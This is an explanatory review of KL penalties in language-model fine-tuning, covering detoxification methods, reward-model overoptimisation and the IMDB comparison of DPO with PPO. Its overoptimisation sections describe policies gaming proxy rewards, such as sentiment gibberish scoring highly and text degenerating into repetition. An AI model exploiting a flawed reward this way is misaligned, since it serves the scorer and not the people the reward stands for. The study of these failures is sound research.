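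When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the text broke down, as it had in the 2019 sentiment task. Given the prompt "I see a Black woman with", the policy wrote "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship" and kept repeating itself up to the length limit. With the penalty, it continued the same prompt with "a large family".

### Quark: sorting text by reward

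Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced PPO with a method closer to ordinary language-model training. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations, and a classifier scores them. Everything goes into a growing pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five equal groups. Each group gets its own label, a special token that goes in front of the text.
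3. The model trains to imitate the texts in all five groups, each with its label.

The model thus learns what text of each quality looks like. To get good text, the user puts the best group's label before the prompt. The model also uses this label when it generates new continuations for the pool, so the best group improves from round to round.

For toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, using Perspective API for both the reward and the evaluation. For comparison, they ran PPO with a KL penalty and took results for older methods from earlier work. Two of those older methods appear below. GeDi uses a second language model to steer every token away from toxic text, and the other method trains the model further on non-toxic documents.

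| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| Further training | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Human raters saw much smaller differences. Lu and colleagues showed people pairs of texts from two methods and asked which was less toxic. Against further training, Quark won 12% of the comparisons and lost 12%, despite a tenfold gap in toxicity probability. The rarity of toxic text can explain much of this. If the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations is 0.36, only about 2% of single texts are toxic, so most pairs contain nothing toxic to notice. Quark and PPO also tied at 12% each, but their classifier scores were also close. Raters judged Quark's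 text more fluent than PPO's in 28% of comparisons, and PPO's more fluent in 18%.

The same paper reports a sentiment task on web text, using a classifier trained on film-review sentences. After neutral prompts, 50% of GPT-2's continuations were positive, and Quark raised this to 95.0%, against 94.1% for PPO. After negative prompts, none of GPT-2's continuations were positive, compared with 47% of Quark's. Training for negative sentiment worked about as well. These percentages are averages over all continuations, unlike the toxicity figures, which describe the worst of 25.

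Quark also has a KL penalty but, unusually, it uses KL(π_ref || π) and sums it over the tokens of texts in the pool instead of fresh samples from the policy. Lu and colleagues showed how toxicity and perplexity changed as β increased, but did not report the KL divergence in either direction.

Removing the penalty made little difference. On validation prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.031 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 13.3. This is probably because Quark keeps training on the whole pool, which includes the original model's continuations, and so already stays close to that model. When Lu and colleagues trained on the best group alone, toxicity probability fell to 0.014, but the text became far more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.43.

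### Measuring drift without KL

Papers in this literature usually report perplexity and diversity instead of KL divergence. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 12 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options. Lu and colleagues computed it with a larger GPT-2. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs or triples divided by the length of the text.

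Perplexity approximates the part of the KL penalty that favours text with a high probability under the reference model, though it is computed with a different model. Diversity is a rough stand-in for the other part, entropy.

If perplexity is the only measure, a policy can improve its score by becoming narrower. In the three-word example, the reference model writes "great", "fine" and "dull" with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and its output has a perplexity of 2.8 under itself. A policy that always writes "dull" has a perplexity of 2.0, so it looks more fluent than the reference model, even though its KL divergence from that model is 0.69 nats. Perplexity can also fall in practice. Faal and colleagues measured it on prompts about seven social groups, and for four of them their trained policy scored lower than the original GPT-2. For prompts about religion, perplexity rose from 71 to 95.

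Diversity has the opposite weakness, since a string of random words scores well by having hardly any repeated pairs. In a milder case, GeDi had a perplexity of 60, more than five times that of GPT-2, but its share of distinct pairs was almost unchanged, so measuring only diversity would have missed the loss of fluency.

KL divergence reflects both lost variety and odd grammar, but because it is a single total, it cannot separate them, as perplexity and diversity together could. Computing KL divergence also requires both models' token probabilities, while perplexity requires only the text and a language model to score it. Perplexity is therefore easier to use with methods such as GeDi, which change the sampling procedure instead of the model.

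### Toxicity against KL from GPT-3

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, plotted toxicity against KL divergence from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, rather than from an SFT model as in the standard test. They wanted to know whether a model should learn to avoid toxic text from the start of training. They therefore trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from random starting values on 3.3 billion tokens, and so had no SFT model to use as a reference. They treated a low KL divergence from GPT-3 as a sign of general ability.

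Their estimate is

average of ln[ p_GPT-3(x) / π(x) ] over 4,096 texts written by GPT-3

The samples come from GPT-3, so the KL divergence is taken in the reverse order from the sentiment plots, and it heavily penalises a model that can no longer write something GPT-3 writes. Every model here starts far from GPT-3 and is trained to get closer, whereas training in the standard test starts at zero nats and moves away from the reference model.

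The best method on the toxicity task resembled Quark. It used a classifier called Detoxify to score every sentence of the training data, then put a label for good or bad in front of each one. At test time, the model generated text after the "good" label. Its average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training, and it had the lowest KL divergence from GPT-3 of the methods that used feedback.

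Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Some of the distance from GPT-3 can come from harmless changes. For example, Korbak suggests in his thesis that the labels themselves add to it, because GPT-3's texts have no labels, unlike the text the model was trained on. The researchers therefore ran other checks. The model trained with labels predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than the ordinary model did, although its text was less diverse. A method that directly lowers the probability of tokens in toxic sentences also greatly reduced toxicity, but the resulting model was very bad at predicting last words.

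The untreated model's average toxicity is only 0.0141, but a model with a low average can still produce some toxic texts. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, 33% of sets of 25 texts contained at least one toxic text. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the classifiers and sampling settings differ, but one would expect a gap like this when toxic texts are rare. Korbak and colleagues also examined the most toxic outputs and found that the improvement held there.

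### Detoxification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to somewhat larger models and kept the older measures of drift. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 XL, along with OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each. Its method uses no reward during training. It first trains a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generates text from tokens to which the original model assigns much higher probability than the copy does. Any other model can then be trained on that text, without adjustments for its size or design.

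The prompts come from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and Detoxify scores the continuations. The table shows results for prompts about disability, which the hate speech used in training did not cover. DExperts is an alternative method that steers each token away from what a toxic model would be likely to generate. "GPT-2 text" means training on ordinary output from GPT-2 XL. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

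| Model | Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | None | 0.82 | 17.3 | 0.41 | 34.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | DExperts | 0.65 | 28.2 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | UniDetox | 0.17 | 10.6 | 0.27 | 30.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 0.49 | 8.6 | 0.42 | 41.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | GPT-2 text | 0.47 | 8.4 | 0.39 | 37.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | UniDetox | 0.26 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 36.3% |

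The drift measures give conflicting results. UniDetox improved OPT-6.7B's perplexity but cut distinct word pairs by a third and accuracy by four points. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so those four points are almost half of the model's margin above chance. DExperts made perplexity much worse but slightly improved accuracy. When LLaMA2-7B was trained on GPT-2's text, its perplexity, diversity and toxicity hardly changed, but its accuracy fell by four points.

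The perplexity scores were computed with LLaMA2-7B, which also generated the text in the last three rows. This makes the figures for LLaMA2-7B and OPT-6.7B hard to compare.

Lu and colleagues did not include KL divergence in their main results, but they used perplexity for a similar purpose. They tuned each rival method for the lowest toxicity it could reach while its perplexity stayed within 10% of UniDetox's highest value, which is the same idea as comparing rewards at a fixed KL. However, a method can meet a perplexity limit by becoming repetitive, as UniDetox itself did at the higher of its two learning rates. They also plotted toxicity against perplexity for many settings, and the same setting had very different effects on different models. For a method that subtracts a "toxic" direction from the model's parameters, one setting gave a perplexity of 26 on OPT-6.7B and 276 on Falcon-7B.

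Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, kept the same four models, prompts and classifier, but their method cleans the data instead of the model. A language model rewrites each toxic text several times, and the program keeps the version that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original meaning. For GPT-2 XL trained on the rewritten texts, toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18 and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Detoxify helps to pick the rewritten texts and also scores the final models, so part of the gain may be specific to that classifier. Shao and colleagues listed toxicity, language-modelling ability and accuracy on MMLU as their three criteria for judging the trained models.

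## 2022: reward against KL when the reward is only a proxy

The classifier's score counts as the true reward in most sentiment and toxicity tests, but in most uses of a language model, the score only stands in for something harder to measure, such as what readers want. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, and what it stands in for is called the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both on the same models. As KL divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. They called this fall overoptimisation and found it with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy.

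### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n continuations of a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The kept texts follow a different distribution from the reference model's ordinary output, so best-of-n is a policy with a KL divergence of its own. The usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let a text's rank u be the share of the reference model's output that scores lower. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy's probability to the reference model's. Averaged over best-of-n samples, its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u), where the average of ln u is −1/n.

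The formula assumes that no two samples tie. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that it is exact when each text has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously. A real model has a finite number of possible texts and may draw the same one twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is then an upper bound, although many earlier papers had used it as an equality.

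Their example of a large error is a model with two equally likely outputs, with rewards 1 and 0. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that only labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", if half of the reference model's reviews are positive. The best of n reviews is negative only when all n are, which has probability 1/2ⁿ.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL with two outcomes (nats) | Share positive |
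|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 93.8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 99.998% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.69 | almost 100% |

The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because picking at random among tied positive reviews adds no divergence. A researcher who used the formula here would plot best-of-128 at more than five times its true KL, making it look inefficient.

With log odds as the reward, ties between different texts are rare and the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that, if every text has a different reward, the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the reference model's most likely text. If that probability is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and at most about 0.03 nats for n = 128.

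### A reward model in place of people

Measuring gold reward with human labellers would have required a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues instead used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, held back 10% of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly simulated a labeller with a sentiment classifier.

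The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had been fine-tuned with supervision on answers to written instructions. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that this starting model averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

They found that simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the gold reward R well. Writing a and b for the fitted constants, to avoid confusion with the penalty β, the curves are

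best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b · ln d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the KL divergence is d² and the gold reward is b·d.

Here is an example with invented constants:

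| | a | b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL where gold reward is back at zero (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16.4 | 1.01 | 121 |

Whatever the constants, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of its peak. Beyond these points, the optimised policy is worse than the model it started from.

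Gao and colleagues chose both formulas after trying several. That would normally be a reason for caution, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), also predicted new results well at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies overoptimised less. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in *b* have a large effect on the peak because *b* appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering *b* from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48.

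More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the preferred answer. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

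Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to texts unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which readers lose patience. They looked beyond random noise in the proxy because noise does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward keeps rising, on average half as fast as the proxy reward.

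### What a KL penalty changed

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model than best-of-n for the same effect, both before and after the peak. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher gold peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done, which is relevant to later comparisons of DPO with PPO.

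Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. In one set of experiments they added penalties of various sizes, which raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. A penalised run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised one but settled at a lower KL, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

A standard plot of reward against KL shows only the reward used in training, so the penalised runs would have looked better on it, even though only the proxy reward had improved. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, so even their runs without a penalty drifted fairly slowly.

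Because the gold reward is itself the output of a model, the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and people's judgments. The 2019 result, in which labellers preferred the human-trained model to the classifier-trained one 77% of the time, concerned the second gap.

### The most reward a given KL allows

For a reward between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's probability that a review is positive, there is a simple ceiling:

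gain in average reward ≤ √(KL/2)

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to any one set of texts. If the reward is between 0 and 1, its average can't rise by more than this distance. The rise is largest when the reward is 1 on every text that became more likely and 0 on the others. The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Mroueh applied to this problem, to show that the distance is at most √(KL/2).

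The bound is close to the truth when half of the reference model's reviews are positive:

| Share positive after training | Least possible KL (nats) | Gain | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, where it no longer rules out any gain. It is also loose for toxicity. Removing the 2.6% of continuations that are toxic requires 0.026 nats and raises the share of clean text by 0.026, while the bound would allow an increase of 0.11.

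Log odds have no fixed range, so they need a different bound. Mroueh showed that if very high scores are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ · √(2·KL), whatever the algorithm. If very high scores are more common than that, the limit is higher.

When the reference model's rewards are exactly normal, the best policy reaches this limit at every KL. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) shifts its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence of the shifted distribution from the original is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in mean reward is exactly σ · √(2·KL). This could explain the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues found puzzling, at least where rewards are roughly normal and training stays near the best policy.

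An exact formula exists for other distributions too. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, showed that the best policy's gain is

β · [KL(π* || π_ref) + KL(π_ref || π*)]

It follows from the equation for the best policy, r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z, by averaging both sides over each model's outputs and subtracting. In the three-word example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.92 and 1.21 nats. Their sum, 2.13, equals the rise in reward from −0.6 to 1.53. Monteiro Paes and colleagues presented the formula as disproving the square-root law, but the two agree when rewards are normally distributed.

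They also estimated the limit from 10,000 reference samples per prompt, using Ziegler and colleagues' reweighting method, and compared it with real methods. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, remained far below the limit even after a wide search for good settings.

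Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw a structural weakness in current reinforcement learning. The 2019 sentiment runs are a reason for some caution about that view, because longer training mostly closed a similar gap there. The plot also leaves out the compute needed to run best-of-n, which must generate n answers every time someone uses it.

### How much KL the preference data can support

These limits assume that the optimiser knows the reward. When it has to learn the reward from preference pairs, the number of pairs sets a second limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, combined the two. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

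σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term arises because M comparisons mention at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also constructed data and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit.

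In practice, a KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises the budget by only about 0.69 nats.

To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M explained 80%, and one in M explained 57%.

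More data clearly brings diminishing returns, but these fits hardly distinguish ln M from √(ln M), because √(ln M) grows by only 40% over a 500-fold increase in data. Statistical tests did favour √(ln M) for the larger proxies when labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of reference samples in these experiments instead of training policies, so PPO might behave differently.

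Their theory also explains a plateau in gold reward better than a fall. Their proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the proxy can't lower gold reward on average. This isn't guaranteed when the proxy is a trained reward model.

### Extreme errors at almost no KL

If the proxy is the gold reward plus an error, the best policy for the proxy multiplies each text's probability by exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β). A text that the proxy overrates by 1 gets 2.7 times too much weight at β = 1, and 55 times too much at β = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cited this exponential to explain why weak penalties make a flawed proxy more harmful. But a smaller β also amplifies real differences in quality, so the outcome depends on whether the highest proxy scores come from quality or from error.

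Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that error in a proxy reward can account for all of the gain from optimizing it. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their result applies to heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0. With such a reward, a policy can reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero.

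The construction gives texts that score above a high threshold t a total probability of 10/t, so they add at least 10 to the average reward. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
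|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a higher threshold makes the gain cheaper without limit. With the exponential tail, the price stays at about 10 nats.

If the high proxy scores come from error and the gold reward has a light tail, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, yet gain almost no gold reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but this does not mean that training would find them. They also proved that lowering β raises the gold reward without limit if the error and the gold reward are independent, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit.

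A classifier's probability can't meet the condition for this failure, because it lies between 0 and 1. By the bound above, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference model can raise the average probability by at most 0.07. Kwa and colleagues listed bounded rewards as one way to prevent the problem.

Log odds are unbounded, so whether the effect occurs depends on how heavy their tail is. Log odds above t mean the classifier gives "negative" a probability below about e^(−t). If every tenfold drop in that probability makes texts rarer by at least some fixed factor, the tail is exponential or lighter, and the effect does not occur. A heavy tail would require near-certain scores to be far more common than that.

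The reward also has a practical ceiling, because a model writing 24 tokens has finitely many possible continuations, and some text has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues noted that a finite set can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they counted a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. In the 2019 sentiment task, PPO without a penalty averaged about +8. Suppose that this is near the maximum, that the reference model averages zero, and that it writes texts scoring this high once in a million times. To raise the average by 1 using only those texts, a policy must write them an eighth of the time, which gives a KL of 1.35 nats, far from zero. The effect therefore looks very unlikely for log odds, although settling this would require measuring a real classifier's tail.

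Kwa and colleagues made such measurements on two openly available reward models. They scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal, so the tail was light. They then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. If the chat model were changed to produce this sequence 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 13 nats and the average reward would rise by only 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases.

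Light tails do not prevent ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggested that Gao and colleagues' proxies failed because their errors depended on quality. Suppose a proxy is accurate for very good and very bad texts but makes large errors on mediocre ones. A score of 10 could come from a text of quality 10, or from one of quality 1 with an error of 9. If errors of 9 are more common than texts of quality 10, selecting for high scores mostly finds mediocre texts. The 2019 gibberish that scored +8 for sentiment is an even worse case, and it did not require a heavy tail.

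### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO overoptimises even though it trains directly on preference pairs and has no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the data set, and they used the model's win rate in place of gold reward.

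They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three compare how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred text, relative to the reference model, with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The difference, multiplied by β, is a margin x, and the methods differ in the loss they apply to it:

- DPO uses ln(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps falling as the margin grows.
- IPO uses (x − 1)², which also penalises a margin above 1.
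- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − x), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse as KL kept growing. IPO drifted less at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

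Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, did about equally well, and the best-of-n formula is quadratic in d. The data therefore support a reward that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favour either formula.

Part of the cause is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues gave an example with three possible responses and two comparisons, one favoring the first response over the second and the other favoring the second over the first. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability. Probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98% therefore give the same loss as 50%, 50% and 0%, although the third response never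 appears in the data. With PPO, a reward model would at least score that third response. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar shift in a small artificial task with a single preference pair, where training made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved probability to sequences outside the data.

Simple features such as length can influence where that probability goes. Summary length explained much more of the change in a summary's probability in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the win rates but did not stop the decline. The usual training statistics were also of little use in predicting it. Within each model size, a model's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs had no clear relation to how often its summaries won.

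## 2023: the IMDB comparison of DPO and PPO

The film-review test took its present form in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews with several methods and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the sentiment classifier's scores. Both methods have the same optimal policy, so the gap reflects how close each came to it in practice. Some later comparisons on larger tasks have favored DPO and others PPO.

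### From the best policy to a loss

DPO starts from the equation that gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, so Rafailov and colleagues removed it by working only with pairs. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

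P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

Z is the same for two continuations of one prompt, so it cancels:

x = β · ( ln[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − ln[π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy until these probabilities fit the labels. If y₁ is the preferred text, the loss for the pair is −ln P, or ln(1 + e^(−x)). The loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two existing texts, so training needs no separate reward model or new samples.

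We can try this on the three-word example, with β = 1 and a single pair in which "great" beats "dull":

| Policy | ln ratio, "great" | ln ratio, "dull" | Margin x | P("great" preferred) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Shifted policy | 1.099 | −1.609 | 2.71 | 93.8% | 0.065 |
| Best policy π* | 1.387 | −2.613 | 4.00 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

The best policy has a margin of 4, the difference between the two rewards, 2 and −2. A labeller who followed the Bradley–Terry model would pick "dull" 1.8% of the time, and the average loss over many such labels would be lowest at a margin of 4.

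The film-review labels don't follow that model, because the text with the higher classifier score is always preferred. A wider margin therefore always lowers the loss, so training on this one pair indefinitely would push the probability of "dull" to zero for any β.

In a training run of ordinary length, β still controls the drift from the reference model, because DPO weights each pair by 1/(1 + e^x), where x is the margin, β times the difference between the pair's two log ratios. This weight is the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 at a margin of 4, where the pair has little further effect on training. A pair reaches that margin when its log ratios differ by 0.8 nats if β = 5, or by 80 nats if β = 0.05.

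Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important. They also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text without the weighting. It was usable for film reviews, but on summaries of Reddit posts, the model filled its output with the word "when".

### The protocol

The experiment ran as follows:

1. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on IMDB reviews. The result was the reference model.
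2. They cut 25,000 prompts from the beginnings of reviews, each 2 to 8 tokens long, and drew four continuations of each from the reference model.
3. SiEBERT, an openly available sentiment classifier, scored the continuations. All six pairs from each set of four went into the training data, with the higher-scoring text marked as preferred.
4. They trained policies with each method, using several settings per method.
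5. After every 100 training steps, until a run converged, they measured the policy's average reward and its sequence-level KL from the reference model on a set of test prompts.

The researchers had first tried a smaller language model and a smaller classifier, but found the text poor and the rewards somewhat inaccurate. The 150,000 pairs also carry less information than 150,000 independent comparisons would. They come from 25,000 rankings of four continuations each, and three of the six pairs in each set are enough to recover its ranking.

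Each method had its own setting for how far a policy could move:

| Method | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | target KL | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood | weight on the rejected text | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Preferred-FT | none; only the random seed changed | |

Preferred-FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred continuations. For standard PPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference pairs, starting from GPT-2-large, and kept the checkpoint that ranked held-out pairs best. For PPO-GT (short for "ground truth"), they replaced the reward model with SiEBERT's scores. They ran PPO-GT both with a public library's default settings and with their own code, which normalised the rewards, was tuned further and drew 1,024 samples per step.

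The sweep had 22 runs. Rafailov and colleagues did not break the total down, but it fits 12 runs for PPO (three versions with four targets each), four each for DPO and unlikelihood, and two for Preferred-FT with different seeds.

The paper describes the SFT stage in two ways, which is a problem for anyone repeating the experiment. According to the main text, training continued "until convergence" on reviews from the training split, but the appendix describes one pass over a subset of the data. The SFT model serves as the reference model, so it sets the zero point of the KL axis and the reward at which every curve begins. A model trained on less of IMDB may also write fewer recognisable reviews, which leaves more for the later training to correct. The paper is also inconsistent about the library used for the default PPO-GT runs, which is trlX in the main text and TRL in the appendix.

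Researchers still use the design. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026), which studies how to choose pairs for labeling, reuses the base model, classifier and KL estimate. It trains on just 175 selected comparisons and plots only the final checkpoint for each β, whereas Rafailov and colleagues also plotted policies from partway through training.

### What DPO's lead can and cannot mean

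DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, ahead of standard PPO and PPO-GT. Rafailov and colleagues called DPO's frontier "by far the most efficient".

DPO's lead over PPO-GT is the more surprising result, because PPO-GT had the exact reward for every text it generated. DPO had only the order of the scores within each set of four continuations, without the size of the differences. PPO also had ample feedback. At 1,024 samples per step, it had received scores for 102,400 texts by the first evaluation, slightly more than the 100,000 used to build DPO's entire data set.

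DPO's higher reward at the same KL cannot come from a better objective. For a known reward, the best policies at different values of β trace a curve that no policy can exceed, and PPO-GT's objective is maximized on that curve. If PPO-GT had reached it, DPO could at most have tied. Wherever DPO earned more reward at the same KL, PPO-GT therefore fell short of the curve by at least the difference. We cannot tell from this comparison how far below the curve DPO was.

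Standard PPO has the same target as DPO only under stricter conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs must be numerous and varied enough to determine the reward of every text. The film-review data don't meet the first condition, as we saw, and no real data set fully meets the second. The argument about the ceiling requires neither condition, so the comparison with PPO-GT is cleaner than the one with standard PPO.

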